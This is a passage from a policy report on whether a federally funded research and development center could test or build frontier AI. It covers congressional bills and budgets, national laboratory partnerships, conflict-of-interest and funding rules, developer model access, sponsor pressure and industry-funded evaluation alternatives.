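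Congress is considering a smaller budget. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the testing office into law and authorize $20 million a year for it through fiscal year 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the office may hire. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The low end of the yearly budget recommended for CAISI+ is more than three times what the bill would authorize, and a laboratory the size of the Software Engineering Institute would cost six and a half times the bill's amount.

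Other bills would require more testing without creating a center to do it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would set up a compulsory testing program at the Energy Department, which sponsors most of the national laboratories. None of these proposals is known to name an FFRDC as the form for a new AI body. H.R. 8516, another bill that would write the testing office into law, comes closest. The text reproduced by Bill Sponsor takes its definition of "Federal laboratory" from a 1980 statute that includes FFRDCs, but it does not assign them a task.

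One proposal is inspired by RAND but has no government sponsor. Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, by the economist Scott Wallsten, recommends an institute of about 14 resident scholars costing $12 million a year. They would study how companies and governments behave, including whether developers' safety policies constrain them, and would not need access to closed models. An irrevocable endowment would pay for the work, so that no funder could influence it. With a 4% annual draw, the endowment would have to start at about $300 million. Wallsten would keep the institute outside government because officials repurposed the original AI Safety Institute in less than two years. This independence suits the policy questions, but the institute could not check a developer's claims about what a model can do.

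### What the Energy Department's laboratories already do

Some national laboratories already test AI with its developers. In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how much a model could help people with tasks in a biology laboratory. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories on a program that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. The program was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. The clearest advantage an existing center has over a private evaluator is access to classified information, which may be needed to judge how dangerous an answer about nuclear weapons is.

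In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a federally funded center, for the weapons laboratories to use. The agreement was for research, but the same arrangement could in principle give testers closer access to a model than they get through a developer's servers.

Most of the Energy Department's effort on AI goes into using it. The Genesis Mission will join the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-driven experiments, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that developers are running short of high-quality training data, and that the laboratories can generate specialized data that is hard to find elsewhere. A laboratory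 might ask for deeper testing access in return for such data, though it would then be testing the products of its own research partners.

Testing could become a larger part of the work. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directs the Energy Secretary and several defense and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing, but the memorandum does not set up a new center for it.

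### Building frontier models

Training a frontier model is a much larger undertaking than testing one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the secure cluster proposed for CAISI+ would have at most 512 chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 by mid-2025. The Energy Department has long run large computing projects, but building a standard supercomputing facility costs it $400 million to $600 million. To stay at the frontier, a center would also have to keep buying newer equipment with a budget that Congress sets each year.

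One argument for having a public laboratory train its own model is that it could examine every part of the model without asking a company's permission, and could delay its use without losing customers. This would not make it easier for the laboratory to test companies' models, which would still need an outside evaluator. Others expect a government project for national security reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

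*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports forecasts that six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy made at a three-hour workshop in 2025. They estimated the chances of who would build the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times as fast, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

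The participants gave a government-led project a 34% chance on average, divided as follows:

| How the government would do it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lead a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Hire a single private contractor | 9% |
| Build it in a government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalize a company partway through | 4% |
| Compel a company by law | 3% |

A national laboratory run as an FFRDC would fit best in the 4% row, although it could also join a consortium. The estimates are uncertain, with an average 90% confidence interval for the total of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave higher estimates than the forecasters (40% against 28%), and discussion changed few minds. In the historical data that the organizers supplied, the government had led 78% of past megaprojects but only 23% of past advances in AI.

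The figure for a government laboratory was low partly because participants thought the government lacked expertise of its own and would prefer arrangements that let it draw on people across the private sector. They also thought that large appropriations would be difficult to secure and that AI might advance too quickly for the government to organize a project in time. A new FFRDC would have looser hiring rules but would add to the delay, since choosing an operator alone usually takes more than a year.

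Even if a center overcame these obstacles, the danger of concentrated power would remain. Participants put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% if a government-led project succeeded. Whoever directed the project would control a system that could rapidly produce better ones, and would also belong to the government that is supposed to oversee AI. A contractor might employ the researchers, but the sponsor would still approve their work and decide how to use the model. Running the project through an FFRDC would therefore do little to spread that power unless Congress authorized someone outside the sponsoring agency to inspect the work and stop it.

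## Whether the independence rules suit frontier AI

An AI center would need to be independent of both the developers whose models it tests and its sponsor, the agency that funds it. The procurement rules deal mainly with independence from companies, and they were written with government suppliers in mind. They offer little protection against a sponsor that dislikes a center's findings.

### What the rules require

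*FAR Overhaul*, the text agencies now use, requires a center to operate in the public interest, be objective, be free from organizational conflicts of interest, and make full disclosure to its sponsor. It also bars a center from using its privileged access to information or facilities to compete with the private sector.

These duties fall on the organization. Rules for individuals come largely from the sponsoring agency, and the Defense Department has detailed ones. Section 235.017 of its supplement to the procurement rules, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, forbids the department to fund one of its centers if a member of the center's board also sits on the board of a for-profit company under contract to the department. The ban does not apply if the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy for board members. A separate department instruction directs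 operators to screen employees, collect disclosures of their financial interests and report conflicts to the sponsor.

A center at the Commerce Department would not fall under either defense rule. Other civilian agencies have had gaps in their conflict-of-interest policies. In 2008 the GAO recommended that Homeland Security and Health and Human Services revise theirs to cover center employees who could influence research findings.

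In 2019, GAO's *Federal Research* found that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centers had policies and practices that included key elements of the department's instruction. At the Institute for Defense Analyses, software checks at the start of each project whether the assigned staff have ties to companies in the field. The institute may waive a financial interest in a single company if it is worth less than $15,000. Staff at the Center for Naval Analyses who skip their ethics training cannot file time cards, so they are not paid until they complete it. A RAND employee who inherited stock in the middle of a project sold it.

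The GAO based this finding on the written policies and on what the centers' representatives told it. This is good evidence that the centers had procedures, but it cannot show whether their research was unbiased. Testing that would require something like giving outsiders a sample of the studies to see whether they reached the same conclusions.

The department's evidence on quality has a similar weakness, since it comes mostly from questionnaires sent to the offices that ordered the work. An office may rate a study highly because it was right or because it supported what the office already wanted to do. The Air Force's 2015 review of Project Air Force highlighted 28 of 207 projects, and an Air Force official told the GAO that RAND had collected the examples.

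### Money from developers

Liu's case for using defense centers as outside assessors depends on the centers not needing developers' money. The Federation of American Scientists proposal attributes this independence to limits on outside work in the centers' sponsoring agreements. That may be true of the four centers Liu names, but other centers' agreements can differ. The codified rule, which FindLaw reproduces, allows for nonsponsors "in or outside of the Federal Government." The Energy Department's standard clause, in CustomsMobile's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement*, permits work for nonsponsors unless the contract provides otherwise. A developer could therefore pay an Energy Department laboratory for tests if the department approved.

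The ban on competing for federal contracts applies to the center but not to its operator's other business. John Weiler, an industry critic who heads the IT Acquisition Advisory Council, alleged to Federal News Network that MITRE had in several cases done research as an FFRDC and then bid on the work of implementing it. The equivalent in AI would be an operator whose center tests a developer's model while another division advises the same developer for a fee.

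RAND received $469.7 million in revenue in fiscal year 2025, about 71% of it from federal agencies, according to its *How We're Funded*. Private-sector clients, including Microsoft's Dutch business, supplied $2.9 million, or 0.6%. Contributions and foundations supplied $91.4 million, nearly a fifth. Most of these donors have no obvious connection to AI, but they include Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and a fund that gave on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. A ban on contracts with developers would not affect this larger source of money.

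Open Philanthropy gave RAND at least $24.5 million for work on emerging technology:

- $5.5 million in 2023, which Open Philanthropy says went to a technology policy training program and a research fund;
- $10.5 million in October 2023, listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*;
- $6 million at some point after July 2024, for the center named in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, which is not an FFRDC;
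- $2.5 million in May 2025, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decided how to spend each gift.

In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy belonged to neither company, and its main backer was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Cruz's larger complaint was that RAND had helped write President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he thought would protect established developers from competition. Other critics thought that RAND's funders exaggerated the danger of catastrophe. Both complaints are about excessive regulation, whereas the usual worry about an evaluator with ties to industry is that it will be too lenient.

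RAND replies that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays for it. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes staff training, project screening, mandatory disclosure and a policy of naming the funders of published research. Politico reported that RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts for the executive order, but a spokesperson later described RAND's part as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has also said that Matheny had no role in writing the order and that its researchers gave technical advice at policymakers' request.

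Nothing in this record shows that a donor changed a result, but the money did draw political objections. In late 2023 members of Congress warned NIST about a planned award to RAND for AI safety research, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. If Commerce chose RAND to run an AI center, the same objections would probably return.

### Access to models

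A center that took no money from developers would still need their models, and nothing in the FAR obliges a company to provide one. The rules do give centers special access to "supplier data," and the Defense Department has run a pilot program that simplified the use of contractors' sensitive data. The GAO counted 33 projects at six centers in the pilot. Officials and centers reported that the simpler process made it feasible to use the data, and centers that had finished projects said it improved their analyses. But those contractors were suppliers to the department, and Commerce has no comparable leverage over a developer whose customers are mostly private.

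Developers now grant access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under nondisclosure agreements, as Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy explain for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). This puts pressure on an evaluator even if the developer doesn't pay it, because an embarrassing report on one model could lead the developer to deny it access to the next. A federally funded center might get more access than a private evaluator, since it cannot use what it learns to compete, but it would still need the developer's permission.

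*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine systems of evaluation in other industries. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, and that private evaluators do most black-box tests and governance audits under public oversight. An FFRDC falls between a public body and a private evaluator. The paper favors public involvement partly because the information is sensitive, and a center could handle such information well. But it also concludes that public bodies need extensive access to models and facilities, which a center could not demand.

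### Staff and board ties

The people best qualified to test frontier models have often worked for a developer, and some will own shares in one. A senior researcher's shares could easily be worth many times the $15,000 threshold. Defense centers usually deal with a conflict by moving the employee. When an employee's spouse worked for the Navy, for example, the Center for Naval Analyses moved the employee to a different project. A center that tests the models of only a few developers would have fewer projects to move people to. It could require staff to sell their shares, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and some candidates would refuse the job.

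Conflicts of interest involving future employers are harder to address. Someone who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it now, but may have nothing to disclose. The FAR's provisions on FFRDCs do not require staff to wait before joining a company they have assessed.

Ties to a company's board can also fall outside the rules. In September 2023 Anthropic named Matheny, who was already running RAND, as one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested, with the power to elect a growing share of the company's directors, reaching a majority within four years. A trustee does not sit on the company's board, so the Defense Department's rule on shared directors, as written, would not cover the position. The department's broader instruction covers chief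 executives who can influence research findings, and would presumably have called for disclosure.

Matheny did not stay long. According to a correction in the online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he left because of a potential conflict of interest, or the appearance of one. Cruz's September 2024 letter still listed him as a trustee. His departure removed the conflict, but it is unclear whether a rule required him to leave or he thought it wise.

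Other people have moved between the same organizations. Paul Christiano, another of the first trustees, resigned before joining the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. In 2026 Tino Cuéllar left the trust to work for Anthropic. These moves show how small the field is, though none is evidence that anyone slanted a finding. A center that refused to hire anyone with a past tie to a developer would struggle to find experienced staff.

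### Pressure from the sponsor

A center owes full disclosure to its sponsor, but the rules give the public no matching right to see its work. Even the Pentagon office in charge of the defense centers has met resistance when it asked for spending data on individual projects, according to the GAO. The sponsor also decides whether to renew the agreement, so a center has good reason to avoid embarrassing the sponsor.

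CAISSI's recent history shows what political pressure on an AI evaluator can look like. The account of its informal reporting line to the White House comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News. Critics fear that the administration could change or mute findings to please the industry. Now that the office has stopped publishing, outsiders have little means of checking whether this has happened. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the office more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

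A contractor-run center would have resisted some of this. Commerce could not have hired and fired the center's director within days, as happened at the testing office in April, because the director would have worked for the operator, though Commerce could still have pressed the operator to replace the director. The White House would also have had less control over the staff's daily work, but it could have learned everything it wanted from Commerce, because the center would have owed Commerce full disclosure.

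Without a right to publish, the center could not have resisted the halt in publication, but its mission would have been somewhat better protected. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed the testing office and changed its priorities in a single statement, whereas changing a center's basic purpose requires public notice and a new round of tests. However, a sponsor can still avoid a certain kind of finding by no longer ordering that kind of study, which doesn't require changing the mission.

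A center can also resist improper requests from its sponsor more firmly if its operator has other income. RAND could refuse such a request because it would survive losing any one of its four centers. A nonprofit that existed only to run the AI center would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it might not survive if the sponsor did not renew the agreement.

### Industry-funded alternatives

On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA, a self-regulatory organization funded by brokerage firms, oversees those firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become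 a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA.

The compulsory stage would solve the access problem, which an FFRDC cannot do by itself. The plan's obvious weakness is its funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because an issuer unhappy with one agency could go to another, while a developer would have only one standards body. Industry would more likely exert pressure through the body's board and budget. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives, but CFR warns that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

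The comparison fits current practice better, because developers can choose their own outside evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and collect fees from developers that opted in. It would also assign an auditor to each job instead of letting the developer choose. An auditor would have less to gain from being lenient, since the developer could not reward it with more work. But a developer that expected a bad result could decline to join.

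Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the government would oversee their clearinghouse, so an administration could pressure it through accreditation and assignments. An FFRDC would be an awkward choice as an auditor because it is not allowed to use its privileged access to compete with private firms. It would be better suited to classified tests that those firms could not perform.

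### Clauses a sponsor could add

The procurement rules allow a sponsoring agreement to include extra provisions "as needed," and the table lists some that would address the pressures on an AI center. Most of the related proposals were written for other kinds of organization.

| Possible clause | Closest existing proposal |
|---|---|
| The center may publish results that are neither classified nor proprietary | The Federation of American Scientists' laboratory plan assumes that staff can publish, but proposes no clause. CFR proposes public ratings, confidential findings for developers and classified technical details, for a standards body |
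| Neither the center nor its operator may take developers' money | None known for an FFRDC. CFR would keep industry money out of standard-setting but use it for shared testing tools |
| Staff must sell their shares in developers | None known. CFR asks for conflict rules for evaluators but does not mention divestment |
| Staff must wait before joining a developer they have assessed | None known. CFR wants rules that discourage people from using evaluation as a step toward a job at a developer |
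| Developers provide access for several years, including to unreleased models | CFR, in agreements that also commit developers to funding |
| Outside experts review the center's work | The Defense Business Board, for defense centers |

Some of these clauses would conflict. CFR would secure access by tying it to developers' funding, but a ban on their money would rule that out. The sponsor would need to offer developers something else, such as access to classified information about threats to their models. Strict rules on shares and later jobs would also make it harder to recruit people who could earn far more at a developer.

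A sponsoring agreement binds only the sponsor and the operator, so developers would have to comply with the access clause only if a law or a separate contract with each of them required it. If the sponsor ignored the right to publish, the operator would have to object to the same agency that decides whether to renew its contract. The two could also agree to drop the right. Congress could prevent that by putting the right in the law that authorizes or funds the center.
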